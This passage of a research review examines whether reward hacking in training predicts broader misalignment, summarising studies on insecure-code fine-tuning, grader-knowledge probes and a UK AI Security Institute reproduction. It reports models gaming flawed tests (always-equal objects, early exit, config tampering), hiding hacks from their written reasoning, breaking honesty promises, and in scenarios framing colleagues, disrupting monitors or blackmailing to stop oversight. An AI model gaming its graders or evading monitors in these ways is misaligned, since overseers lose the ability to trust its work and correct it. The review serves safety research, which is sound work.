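# Does misbehaviour in the training environment predict misalignment on unrelated tasks? The evidence across training checkpoints

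## What is predicted, from what, and at which points in training

Emergent misalignment is harmful, deceptive or power-seeking behaviour that a language model shows on unrelated tasks after training on some narrow kind of bad behaviour. Developers can track the narrow behaviour at every step because training already produces most of the evidence. Measuring behaviour on unrelated tasks takes separate tests, which require more resources and which developers run less often. Several research groups have measured both during training, which makes it possible to check whether the narrow behaviour predicts the broader misalignment. Their answers differ, partly because they trained different models in different ways, and partly because "predict" can mean at least four things.

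### Training, checkpoints and runs

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection between the network's nodes. Training adjusts these weights. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text and then refine it. One of the two refinement methods relevant here is supervised fine-tuning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as further training on a specific dataset to improve the model in that domain. The dataset contains example answers, and the weights shift until the model's own answers resemble the examples.

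In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without being given answers, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that checks the result. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) states that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. The model therefore has to come across a way of cheating, by chance or through a hint, before training can make it more common.

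In both methods the weights change in small steps, and the developer can save a copy, called a checkpoint, at any of them. A run is one training process from start to finish with one random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as the order of the examples. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, saved a checkpoint every five steps in fine-tuning runs of about 40 steps, or eight per run. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used reinforcement learning runs of 24 steps and repeated each condition four or five times because runs with identical settings can end differently. Eight checkpoints from one run show how a model changes during training, but measuring how much results vary between runs requires the final checkpoints of several runs.

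### Proxy reward, gold reward and reward hacking

The score a model trains on is seldom what the developer wants. For example, developers use passing unit tests as a proxy for working code and user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation (Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). Researchers call the flawed score the proxy reward and the score that reflects the intended task the gold reward.

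Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the two come apart. They appointed one large scoring model as the gold standard, trained smaller models to imitate its judgements, and then optimised language models against the imitations. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward went on climbing. For reinforcement learning they fitted the gold reward with

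R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. A developer who sees only the proxy cannot tell from its rise on which side of that peak a checkpoint lies.

Reward hacking means earning a high training reward without doing the intended task. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a proxy unhackable if increasing the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward, and they showed that, over all stochastic policies, this holds only when one of the two reward functions is constant. Almost any useful proxy can therefore be hacked in principle, though a particular model may not find the hack.

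Misbehaviour in training ranges from padded or flattering answers to tampering with the grader. Most of the evidence on broader misalignment comes from programming, where the hacks are concrete. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on contest problems, with a proxy reward based on an incomplete set of tests. A model could submit an object that evaluates as equal to anything the tests compare it with, end the program early, or interfere with a configuration file of the testing tool. Beigi and colleagues count an attempt as a hack when it earns at least 0.8 of the proxy reward but less than 0.1 of the gold reward, which comes from the complete set of tests. The hack rate is the share of attempts that meet both conditions. Solutions that pass the proxy and score between 0.1 and 0.8 on the gold tests go in a separate class,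 "narrow-honest", so the hack rate depends somewhat on the chosen boundary between cheating and sloppy work.

### The insecure-code result

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers that contained insecure code and did not mention the flaws. When asked about topics unrelated to programming, the model then talked about killing humans and taking over the world, neither of which appeared in the training data. A comparison model fine-tuned on secure code showed no such change.

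Other groups soon found the effect in more settings, and then found limits to it. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance answered a request for quick ways to make money with "Rob a bank". OpenAI also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for incorrect answers. However, Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect consistently (in both of two seeds) in only 2 of 12 open models, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it is sensitive to superficial details such as the length of the training answers.

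In all these experiments, researchers chose the bad behaviour and trained it in deliberately. A study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, also from 2025, came closer to ordinary development, in which developers unintentionally reward hacking by leaving loopholes. Models in the study learned to hack Anthropic's own coding environments and then misbehaved on unrelated evaluations.

### What a developer can measure on the training task

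An in-domain signal is any quantity measured on the training task or close to it. The easiest to obtain is the loss, which training computes anyway. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the example answers. Measuring skill on held-out examples of the task takes a little more work. Schreiber and Goldstein tested how well each checkpoint had learned to write insecure code. There, skill and misbehaviour are the same thing because the task is itself the bad behaviour. In reinforcement learning they are different things, and the reward doesn't distinguish them because it rises whether the model is getting better at programming or at fooling the tests.

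The rate of misbehaviour, usually the hack rate, is more direct but harder to obtain than it looks. Each attempt has to be judged as a hack or not, and outside an experiment there is often no gold reward to settle the question. Developers instead rely on a monitor, typically another model that reads the attempts. In describing the safeguards for its Astra model, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored model.

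It also matters how closely the tasks used to measure the hack rate resemble the training task. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a model in hackable coding environments and then gave it new programming problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that the model could pass only by cheating. On LiveCodeBench problems with such tests, its hack rate rose from 3% to 38%. Hacking rose only slightly on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note that the grader scores by counting phrases like "grateful". Hacking a thank-you note is different from the training task but much less serious than sabotage, so a study that counts it as broader misalignment sets a lower bar than one that looks for deception or harm.

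Researchers can also measure what the model knows or represents internally, which may change before its behaviour does. Beigi and colleagues show each checkpoint the same problems and candidate solutions. They ask it whether the solution is correct, whether the grader will accept it, and what the grader fails to check, and two other models score the replies from 0 to 5. Because the problems and solutions stay the same, changes in the score reflect changes in the model. They also look for the same knowledge in the activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads a prompt. They average the activations over high-scoring cases, subtract the average over low-scoring ones, and measure how far each checkpoint's activations point in the resulting direction.

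OpenAI found a different kind of internal signal, a pattern of activity that is strong when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters and that grows after fine-tuning on incorrect data. The company calls it the "misaligned persona" and hopes to build an early-warning system on such patterns. But OpenAI identified the pattern on the prompts it used to test for misalignment, so it is an easier way to measure out-of-domain misalignment. It would count as an in-domain signal only if it also appeared on training prompts.

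### How researchers test behaviour elsewhere

The simplest out-of-domain test asks a model open questions and measures the share of its answers that a second model judges misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein instead used 240 unfinished sentences, with three completions each. One began with a friend's betrayal. After training on secure code, a model completed it with the end of the friendship, but after training on insecure code, the same model wrote about tracking the friend down with a gun. Such answers are quick to collect, but what a model writes about a friend is only indirect evidence of what it would do with access to a company's email.

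Agentic scenarios are meant to close that distance by giving the model a role, information and a chance to act. In one that Jose and Stastny adapted, the model works as an assistant at a trading firm and learns from emails that the firm will expand its AI programme if one more human manager is caught breaking securities rules, a violation the model could invent. In another, the firm is about to install a monitoring system that would detect misaligned reasoning, and the model has material it could use to blackmail someone into stopping the installation.

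Jose and Stastny used Petri, an automated auditing tool in which an auditor model invents a situation from a short instruction and carries on a conversation of many turns. A judge then scores the transcript on several dimensions, eight in this case. They used 101 instructions and averaged the eight scores with the results of the two scenarios, each run 100 times, so one model's score is based on at least 300 transcripts. A research group with 24-step runs can repeat this at every checkpoint of every run, but doing so is much less attractive for a developer whose training takes weeks.

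These scores need a comparison, because models sometimes give bad answers before any training, and harmless fine-tuning can make them worse. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore subtract the result of an otherwise identical run on secure code. The equivalent for reinforcement learning is a no-hack control run, which uses the same training but closes the loopholes. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained such controls at the UK AI Security Institute, and one of them drifted slightly towards misalignment without any hacking. The quantity to predict is therefore the excess over the control. Whether the questions and scenarios measure that excess well is a separate problem.

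### Four senses of "predict"

If a group has measured both misbehaviour in the training environment and misalignment on unrelated tasks at several checkpoints, the claim that one predicts the other can mean any of the following. The examples are invented.

| Sense | Example |
|---|---|
| The two measures agree at the same checkpoint | Of 20 checkpoints, the ones with the highest hack rates also give the most harmful answers. |
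| One rises before the other within a run | The hack rate passes 25% at step 100, and harmful answers pass 5% at step 140. |
| One forecasts the outcome of a run not yet seen | A rule fitted to ten finished runs picks out, at step 100 of an eleventh, that it will end badly. |
| Changing one changes the other | A developer closes the loophole at step 100, and harmful answers become rarer along with the hacks. |

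A hack rate that tracks harmful answers only at the same checkpoint gives no advance notice, though it could still save money if it let a developer skip the expensive test. A hack rate that rises earlier does give notice. The lead is the number of training steps between the onsets of the two measures, where onset is the first checkpoint at which a measure crosses a stated threshold. In the invented example the lead is 40 steps, but it might have been 15 if the threshold for harmful answers had been 2%. With checkpoints only every 20 steps, a lead of 15 steps could not have been distinguished from no lead.

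When a signal appears before misalignment in one training run, developers learn this only after the run. To use the signal in the next run, they need a rule that also holds for runs that weren't used to make it, and few studies in this area test for that. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does so for the related problem of predicting misalignment from the fine-tuning data before training. It tests its method on models and datasets that weren't used to build it. Given one case in which a failure emerged and one in which it did not, the method ranks them correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method predicts from the data rather than from a signal in the run, but any claim to forecast misalignment should be tested this way.

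Evidence that hacking predicts broader misalignment does not show that preventing hacking would prevent the misalignment. If both have a common cause, training a model not to hack could leave the misalignment in place and remove the only warning of it.

### Why developers want to know, and where the views divide

A reliable signal would let a developer stop a run early, return to a clean checkpoint, or repair the environment before the damage spread. Developers usually audit the finished model instead and retrain it if it fails. Chen and colleagues describe this as slow and expensive, and warn that repeated correction could teach the model to hide its faults. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that covert pursuit of other goals can increase for a time and then become hard to detect, as the model stops reasoning about it openly, so an audit of the last checkpoint would miss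 it. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that training on flawed rewards could be one factor behind recent incidents in which models broke rules they knew, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Beigi and colleagues argue that a model trained on a flawed grader learns what the grader misses, and that developers can measure this knowledge in-domain and use it to predict misalignment elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues got models to hack consistently, but the broader misalignment they saw was inconsistent. Schreiber and Goldstein find that misalignment appears after the model has nearly mastered the trained task. Betley and colleagues had anticipated this delay by comparison with grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, models that learned to hack became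 broadly misaligned unless the training prompt had stated that hacking was acceptable.

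## The case that it does: a model's knowledge of its grader as an early warning

Beigi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that something in the training environment appears before broader misalignment. Their proposed signal is the model's knowledge of its grader, rather than its hack rate. They call this knowledge PRIME ("Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation") and say it appears well before the model cheats often. If they are right, a developer could get a warning from checkpoints that still look well behaved.

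### Training against a flawed set of tests

Their main model is Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open programming model with 14 billion weights. They trained it on 3,200 contest problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several solutions to the same problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A program's reward is the share of the incomplete tests it passes. The model sees only the problem statement, without the tests or any hint that the testing setup has three loopholes.

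The pass rate on the flawed tests rises to 0.86 over the run. The pass rate on the complete tests peaks at 0.49 near step 100 and then falls to 0.12, much as the gold reward does in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curves. Programs that pass the flawed tests but only some of the complete ones become more common between the honest and cheating phases. Outright hacks become dominant last and level off at about 65% of attempts.

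### Three questions about a finished program

Beigi and colleagues separately ask the model whether a finished program is correct, whether the grader would accept it, and how it could pass and still fail the task. The model gets no test results or scores. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the answers. The two judges agreed on whether an answer deserved at least a 4 out of 5 in 94% of audited cases, and human annotators agreed with them in 92%.

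The summary score Φ uses only the hacks among the finished programs. With n such examples, the score at step t is

Φ(t) = (1/n) · (number of examples on which all three answers rate at least 4)

A Φ of 0.35 therefore means that on 35% of the hacks, the model gives a clear verdict on the program, a specific prediction about the grader, and a specific account of the gap between the two.

The rubric rates how clear and specific an answer is, not whether it is correct. This matters most for the question about solving the problem. At step 40, the model defended the hack as a correct solution in its reasoning on 82% of the fixed examples and admitted that the hack failed the task on only 11%. By step 200, the figures were 14% and 74%. A model that is confidently wrong can therefore score high on that question early in training. The problem affects Φ as a whole less, because a model that explains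 in detail how a program passes the tests without doing the task has usually noticed that the program doesn't do the task.

Asking the model directly also reveals knowledge that a monitor reading its reasoning would miss. About a third (32.7%) of the exploit mechanisms that the model could explain when asked did not appear in the reasoning it wrote while solving problems.

Someone has to supply the hacks, which is difficult in practice. A developer who has programs that beat the grader would normally close those loopholes, and the loopholes that cause trouble are the ones nobody has found. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that a controlled set of known exploits may not capture the variety of real ones. They have some evidence that the measurement carries over to other exploits. When they looked for the same knowledge in the model's activations and held out one family of exploits, the activations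 still separated high-scoring from low-scoring answers well, with an area under the curve between 0.81 and 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Knowledge first, sustained hacking later

The three kinds of knowledge appear in a fixed order. Judging correctness crosses the onset threshold of 0.25 at about step 27, predicting the grader at step 47, and reasoning about the gap at step 103. Sustained hacking begins at about step 164, some 60 steps after the last of the three. Beigi and colleagues define sustained hacking as a hack rate of at least 0.25 at two evaluations in a row.

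The same sequence appears slightly earlier in the activations, at steps 22, 43 and 96. But the researchers computed the directions they used to detect it from the step 200 checkpoint, then applied them to earlier checkpoints. A developer at step 96 of a new run would not have those directions yet, and would need directions from a previous run that still worked in the new one.

This ordering concerns sustained hacking. Some hacking must come before the rise in the hack rate, or training would have nothing to reinforce. In an example from Beigi and colleagues, the model at step 40 submits an object that compares as equal to anything and reasons that this satisfies the task. By step 140 it submits the same trick but writes that this does not solve the problem and that the tests will accept it anyway. In this example, the model first hacks occasionally and mistakes the hack for a solution, then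 recognises what the hack is, and then hacks habitually. The onsets show that the model has this knowledge before hacking becomes a habit.

### Forecasting hacks that have barely begun

A signal that rises early is of little use if the hack rate itself, read at the same moment, would forecast just as well. Beigi and colleagues test this with 200 checkpoints from before the onset of sustained hacking. They sort them by Φ and by current hack rate, and then look at the hack rate 20 steps later:

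| Φ now | Hack rate now: under 5% | 5 to 15% | 15 to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Middle | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| High | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

Checkpoints that hardly hack but have a high Φ later reach a hack rate of 0.37, compared with 0.25 for checkpoints that already hack in 15 to 30% of attempts but have a low Φ. Going from low to high Φ adds 0.32 to 0.44 to the later hack rate, depending on the column, while going from the lowest to the highest current hack rate adds only 0.20 to 0.30. Within this table, Φ therefore predicts later hacking better than the current hack rate does, although this partly depends on where the researchers drew the boundaries between groups.

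The table warrants caution because its nine cells share 200 checkpoints, and Beigi and colleagues do not say how many fall in each. If knowledge of the grader normally comes before hacking, checkpoints with a lot of hacking and little knowledge should be rare, so the 0.25 in the top right corner may rest on very few cases. Checkpoints with a high Φ also tend to come later in training, when hacking is about to start anyway, and the researchers do not compare forecasts from Φ with forecasts from the step number alone. They also do not report testing the table on runs that were not used to make it.

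*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) gives an idea of how well the step number could forecast onset, using 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with loopholes. It defines onset more strictly, as the first step at which at least half of all attempts are hacks. Repeated runs with identical settings reached onset at different times, and a higher hack rate at the start did not reliably mean an earlier onset. When five runs were used to estimate the median onset of five others with the same settings, the estimate was off by 23.5% on average. For an onset at step 164, that would be about 39 steps. If the models of Beigi and colleagues vary as much, earlier runs would be a poor guide to when the next one will start cheating, and a signal from the run itself would be useful. Beigi and colleagues report Φ's own lead only for averaged trajectories, so their results don't show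 how much it varies between runs.

Deng and colleagues also forecast hacking without measuring the model's knowledge of its grader. Their simulator tracks the probabilities that the model will solve each training problem, hack it or do neither. They fit it to ten runs of a small model to estimate how a rewarded hack on one problem changes these probabilities on the others, then use it to simulate training under new settings. For eight untried combinations of settings on a larger model, the median predicted onset of hacking was off by 11.3%, and the predicted and actual onsets had a rank correlation of 0.85. The method needs a reliable detector of hacks and reference runs in the same environment, and it forecasts only hacking. Still, a knowledge probe should have to forecast hacking better than this method does.

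EleutherAI, a research group that works mainly with open models, tried to estimate the hack rate while it is still too low to observe. Its researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on cheating solutions, let the copy write out its reasoning, and used the opening words of that reasoning to start off the original model. This produces many more hacks than the model would commit unprompted, so each one has to count for less. The correction is a standard technique, importance sampling:

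estimated hack rate = average of [ h · p(y) / q(y) ]

Here y is the opening, h is 1 if the attempt ends in a hack and 0 otherwise, p(y) is the probability that the original model writes that opening, and q(y) is the probability that the copy does.

This failed as a measurement early in training, when it would have been most useful. At the first checkpoint the estimate was about 3 in a billion, while sampling the model without any prompting gave about 3 in 10,000. Later the estimates rose above 1, which is impossible for a rate. Early hacks came mostly from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce bad code, so openings about cheating led the researchers to the wrong kind of hack. This explanation fits the example from step 40. Of the 56 hacks that EleutherAI examined at checkpoint 15, 62.5% had no words about exploiting or cheating in their reasoning, compared with 16.7% of 192 at checkpoint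 44.

The trend in the estimates predicted later hacking better than their level did. Its slope over the first three checkpoints perfectly separated the 6 cases in which a type of exploit later exceeded a 10% hack rate from the 10 in which it did not. The likelihood that the model assigned to ready-made exploits did no better than chance. But EleutherAI acknowledges that this was an easy test. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on unrelated material, so the method mostly had to tell a model trained to cheat from one that wasn't. The training was also supervised fine-tuning, which gave a more predictable learning curve than reinforcement learning. Despite these limits, the result suggests that deliberate hacking has a measurable build-up, even though the first hacks are accidents.

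### From hacking to misalignment on unrelated tasks

Beigi and colleagues also tested whether Φ predicts misalignment beyond cheating on the training task. They computed Φ on the programming examples for every saved checkpoint and asked each checkpoint the questions from Betley and colleagues' insecure-code study. The questions contain no programming and don't mention a grader. Checkpoints with a higher Φ gave more misaligned answers. A linear fit accounts for 77% of the variation in misalignment (R² = 0.77), and the rank correlation is 0.87.

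The researchers do not state how many checkpoints or runs these figures come from. They acknowledge that both quantities rise during training, which is enough by itself to produce a high correlation. They therefore base their argument on timing, because the onset of Φ comes about 45 steps before the rise in misaligned answers.

Φ crosses its threshold of 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking starts near step 164. If Φ's 45-step lead over misalignment is counted from the same crossing, misalignment rises near step 169. A developer watching the hack rate would then have about 5 steps' notice, compared with 45 for one watching Φ. Beigi and colleagues do not say how many steps separate their evaluations, so 5 steps may be no lead at all.

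Whether the comparison is fair depends on the thresholds. The ones for Φ and hacking are fairly even-handed. Φ levels off at 0.77, so its threshold of 0.35 is 45% of the final level, while the hacking threshold of 0.25 is 38% of the final 0.65. The researchers chose 0.35 after the fact, as a description, but report the same order for nearby values. They give no threshold for misalignment. A 5% share of misaligned answers and a 20% share could be dozens of steps apart, so the 45 steps would shrink or grow depending on the threshold used.

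A developer would also act before a quarter of all attempts were hacks. The hack rate was 0.25 at step 164 and about 0.40 at step 180, and a straight line through these two points reaches 5% near step 143. An alarm set at 5% would have sounded some 26 steps before misalignment rose. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that much of the hack rate's apparent weakness as a warning comes from setting the alarm so high. Φ would still give a warning perhaps 20 steps earlier, but it would require more elaborate measurement.

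Beigi and colleagues show that Φ and the hack rate together forecast hacking better than the hack rate alone. They do not show that adding Φ also improves forecasts of misalignment, and they do not report how well the hack rate itself correlates with misaligned answers. Misalignment could follow hacking, as it did in Jose and Stastny's runs when the prompt had not permitted the hacks.

### What happens when the grader changes

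In ordinary training, a model's knowledge of its grader and its hacking rise together, so it is hard to tell which one misalignment goes with. Separating them requires changing the reward partway through. Beigi and colleagues did this at about step 180, when Φ was 0.74 and the hack rate was 0.40. They copied the model and continued training under different rewards, without telling the model about the change.

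Three branches each had two of the loopholes closed and one left open. In each, the model switched to the remaining loophole, and 60 steps later its hack rate for that loophole was between 0.49 and 0.61. Its ability to explain the remaining loophole rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the loophole did. The switch counts against the idea that the model had merely memorised one trick, and it means that closing only some of an environment's loopholes may achieve little.

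The most informative branch used the gold reward, which rewarded only real solutions. The hack rate fell from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 steps and then to 0.03, while Φ stayed at about 0.73. The model had almost stopped cheating but could still explain how to cheat as well as before. After 80 steps on the gold reward, the researchers brought back the flawed tests in a further branch, and hacking returned to its onset threshold in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Retained knowledge is a plausible reason, but another is that 3% of attempts were still hacks, so training had something to reinforce from the start.

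Based on the table above, a checkpoint with a hack rate under 5% and a high Φ should be hacking in 37% of attempts 20 steps later, but on the gold branch it was hacking in about 3%. The forecast holds only while the loopholes stay open. A developer who repaired the environment after a warning could not use Φ to check that the repair had worked, though a persistently high Φ would be a reason to expect hacking if another loophole turned up.

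The gold branch could also show whether misalignment follows the hack rate or Φ. If misaligned answers became less frequent as the hack rate fell, misalignment would depend on what the model is doing, and the hack rate would be the thing to watch. If they stayed frequent while Φ stayed high, misalignment would follow what the model has learned, and a low hack rate after a repair would be falsely reassuring. The researchers could test this by putting the questions they had already used to checkpoints they had already trained, but they report no such measurement in the main text or the appendices.

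Training on random scores, by contrast, lowered Φ from 0.74 towards 0.15, its level in an honest model, and reduced hack-like attempts to between 4 and 7%. Beigi and colleagues conclude that a model keeps its knowledge of its grader under any consistent reward, but gradually loses it under an inconsistent one. However, random rewards could also make a model's answers worse in general, which could lower Φ even if the model kept the knowledge, because Φ requires three clear answers in a row.

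### Whether the knowledge drives the behaviour

Beigi and colleagues also removed the directions for all three kinds of knowledge from the model's activations. This lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. Programming accuracy on problems without a grader fell only from 0.61 to 0.59, whereas removing a direction associated with programming success lowered it to 0.44. So the knowledge seems to play some part in causing the hacks. But the intervention also reduced the number of programs that pass the flawed tests and some of the complete ones, and it increased ordinary failures, so the researchers do not offer it as a remedy. They report no effect on misaligned answers. For misalignment elsewhere, they claim a correlation across checkpoints that supports an early warning, but not a complete causal account.

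Other models gave similar results, with one exception. A version with 1.5 billion weights ended with a Φ of 0.10 and a hack rate of 0.08, and one with 7 billion reached 0.62 and 0.48. Models from two other families, OLMo and Llama 3, were close to the 7-billion version. In all three families, versions tuned to follow instructions had a higher Φ than their untuned counterparts, perhaps in part because they give clearer answers, which the rubric rewards. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 had the highest Φ in this comparison, 0.82, but hacked less than the other tuned models, at a rate of 0.48. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training prevented some of the hacking. A threshold for Φ that works for one model may therefore give false alarms in another.

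All of the evidence above comes from programming problems with executable tests. A much larger training run provides independent evidence that models become more attentive to their graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. It tested whether a checkpoint acts on its beliefs about the grader, which Φ does not measure. The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and the users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The more the code changes with the grader's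 described preference, the more the model is trying to satisfy the grader.

This sensitivity trended upwards during training when averaged over 14 programming evaluations, although its strength varied between them. There was little change when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users against leadership. The researchers avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because capable models can recognise such a question as a test and answer accordingly. As models become more capable, they could also recognise the direct questions behind Φ as tests, and a model that played down what it knew would get a lower score.

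Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one programming task, the model promises a supervisor to be honest and later finds that it can finish the job only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it in 87% of attempts if the documents had described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and in 9% if they had described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Knowledge of a grader could therefore plausibly lead to a kind of misconduct that nobody had trained in, and the effect grew during training. But such knowledge is an imperfect predictor of harm, because the late checkpoint was either less or more honest than the early one, depending on what it believed the grader rewarded.

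## The case that it does not: models that learn to cheat and little else

Anthropic's 2025 study is the best-known evidence that a model which learns to cheat in training will also misbehave elsewhere. Outsiders can't inspect its training environments or model weights, so Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment in March 2026 with open models and tools to see whether the result would replicate. Their models consistently learned to cheat, but the broader misalignment was inconsistent and mostly mild. A later experiment with more varied environments found almost none. If these results are typical, a developer can infer little from a high hack rate about how a model behaves on unrelated tasks.

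### The UK AI Security Institute's reproduction

Golechha and colleagues trained two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. Olmo 3's developers publish every stage of its training. The tasks were contest programming problems with the same three loopholes that Beigi and colleagues used. The researchers kept only problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely solved, which made hacking more consistent.

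To get the hacking started, the researchers told the models about the loopholes in one of two ways, both taken from Anthropic's study. In the prompted setting, they described the hacks in plain English in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. In the other setting, called synthetic document fine-tuning, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and papers that described the hacks, and then did not mention the hacks in the prompt.

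All four models learned to hack in the prompted setting, under most of the training configurations the researchers tried. After training on the synthetic documents, each Olmo model learned to hack in both of its runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

Golechha and colleagues used four of the six misalignment tests in Anthropic's study. They dropped one that asked models about their goals, because its original judge had counted evasive answers as misaligned, and one that required decoding a cipher, because most of the open models could not do it. The remaining tests were the open questions from Betley and colleagues' insecure-code study, another set called Alignment Questions, and two scenarios, Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague, which give the model a chance to disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses, with instructions to count only clear ill intent,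 such as power-seeking or deliberate harm, and to pass answers that were merely confused.

The table shows the percentage of responses that were misaligned. The prompted rows come from the runs where the researchers found the most serious misalignment, so they are not typical of that setting.

| Run | Published average | Open questions | Alignment Questions | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague |
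|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, Olmo 7B | 4.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 |
| Prompted, GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Prompted, Olmo 32B | 6.4 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 |
| Documents, Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
| Documents, Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
| Documents, Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| Documents, Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

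Each published average equals the sum of the four scores divided by six, apparently because the two discarded tests still count as zeros. Dividing by four would raise the averages to about 6 to 10% for the prompted runs and 9 to 19% for the runs with synthetic documents.

The average across the four tests describes these models poorly. In the most misaligned run, the misalignment rate was 65% on Frame Colleague and averaged 4% on the other three tests. The rate on the open questions, which Beigi and colleagues used for their correlation, stays between about 1 and 4% in every row. Researchers would have been alarmed if they had run only Frame Colleague, but would have concluded that hacking led to hardly any misalignment if they had asked only the open questions.

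### How much of the misalignment came from hacking

After training on the synthetic documents, Olmo 32B ended significantly more misaligned than its no-hack control run. The result for Olmo 7B is less clear. Its first run had the highest score, but its control also drifted towards misalignment, so reinforcement learning on ordinary programming problems was apparently enough to produce some of the change.

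The documents also produced some of the misalignment. Anthropic had found no increase from its documents alone, but Golechha and colleagues measured a significant one in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B before any reinforcement learning. GPT-OSS-120B then never learned to hack, so a developer watching only its hack rate would have missed the increase.

Because of a configuration mistake, the researchers used the prompt that also described the hacks to train models that had read the documents. All four models learned to hack. Average misalignment rose significantly in three of them, reaching 14.8% in one Olmo 7B run, but fell significantly in GPT-OSS-120B. That same model became more misaligned in another setting, where it did not hack.

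The low scores still don't prove that hacking is harmless. As a check, Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, the standard way to produce emergent misalignment. This raised its average score by about 4 percentage points and hardly changed its answers to the open questions. Learning to hack had therefore made the model about as misaligned as training on insecure code did. The researchers don't know whether 4 points is close to the most these tests can register in open models of this size. If it is, part of the gap between their results and Anthropic's comes from the models and the tests rather than from hacking itself.

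### The KL penalty

One setting changed the models' written reasoning a good deal without preventing the hacks. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting away from the model's original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so that training maximises

reward − β · KL divergence

A larger β puts a larger penalty on any change in what the model writes. Golechha and colleagues mainly compared β = 0 with β = 0.02.

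Olmo 7B hacked at similar rates under both values. With the penalty, however, it more often worked through the problem honestly in its reasoning and then submitted a hack, even though its instructions said that its reasoning must match its output. This may be because the model would have written honest reasoning before training, so keeping that reasoning avoids most of the penalty, and a hack takes only a few lines of code.

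Golechha and colleagues saw more misalignment without the penalty, when models reasoned openly about the hack. They suggest that a model which hacks without mentioning it may have memorised the trick, and that this has less effect on its behaviour elsewhere. With one style of hint, Olmo 32B averaged 8.6% misalignment without the penalty (β = 0) and 4.4% with it (β = 0.1). But a higher penalty also slows the learning of hacks, which could account for some of the difference, and Olmo 7B averaged 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with it. The researchers say they have too few runs to claim that the penalty reduces misalignment.

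They also acknowledge that a model that has learned to keep its hacks out of its reasoning may keep other things out too, which would make its misalignment harder to detect. The penalty would then lower the misalignment score more than the misalignment itself.

### One run measured throughout

The reproduction's choice of checkpoints is its main weakness as evidence about prediction during training. Golechha and colleagues tested every checkpoint for misalignment in only one run, an Olmo 7B run with synthetic documents that was among their most misaligned. For each of the other runs, they picked one checkpoint by hand, just after the model's hacking rate reached its peak.

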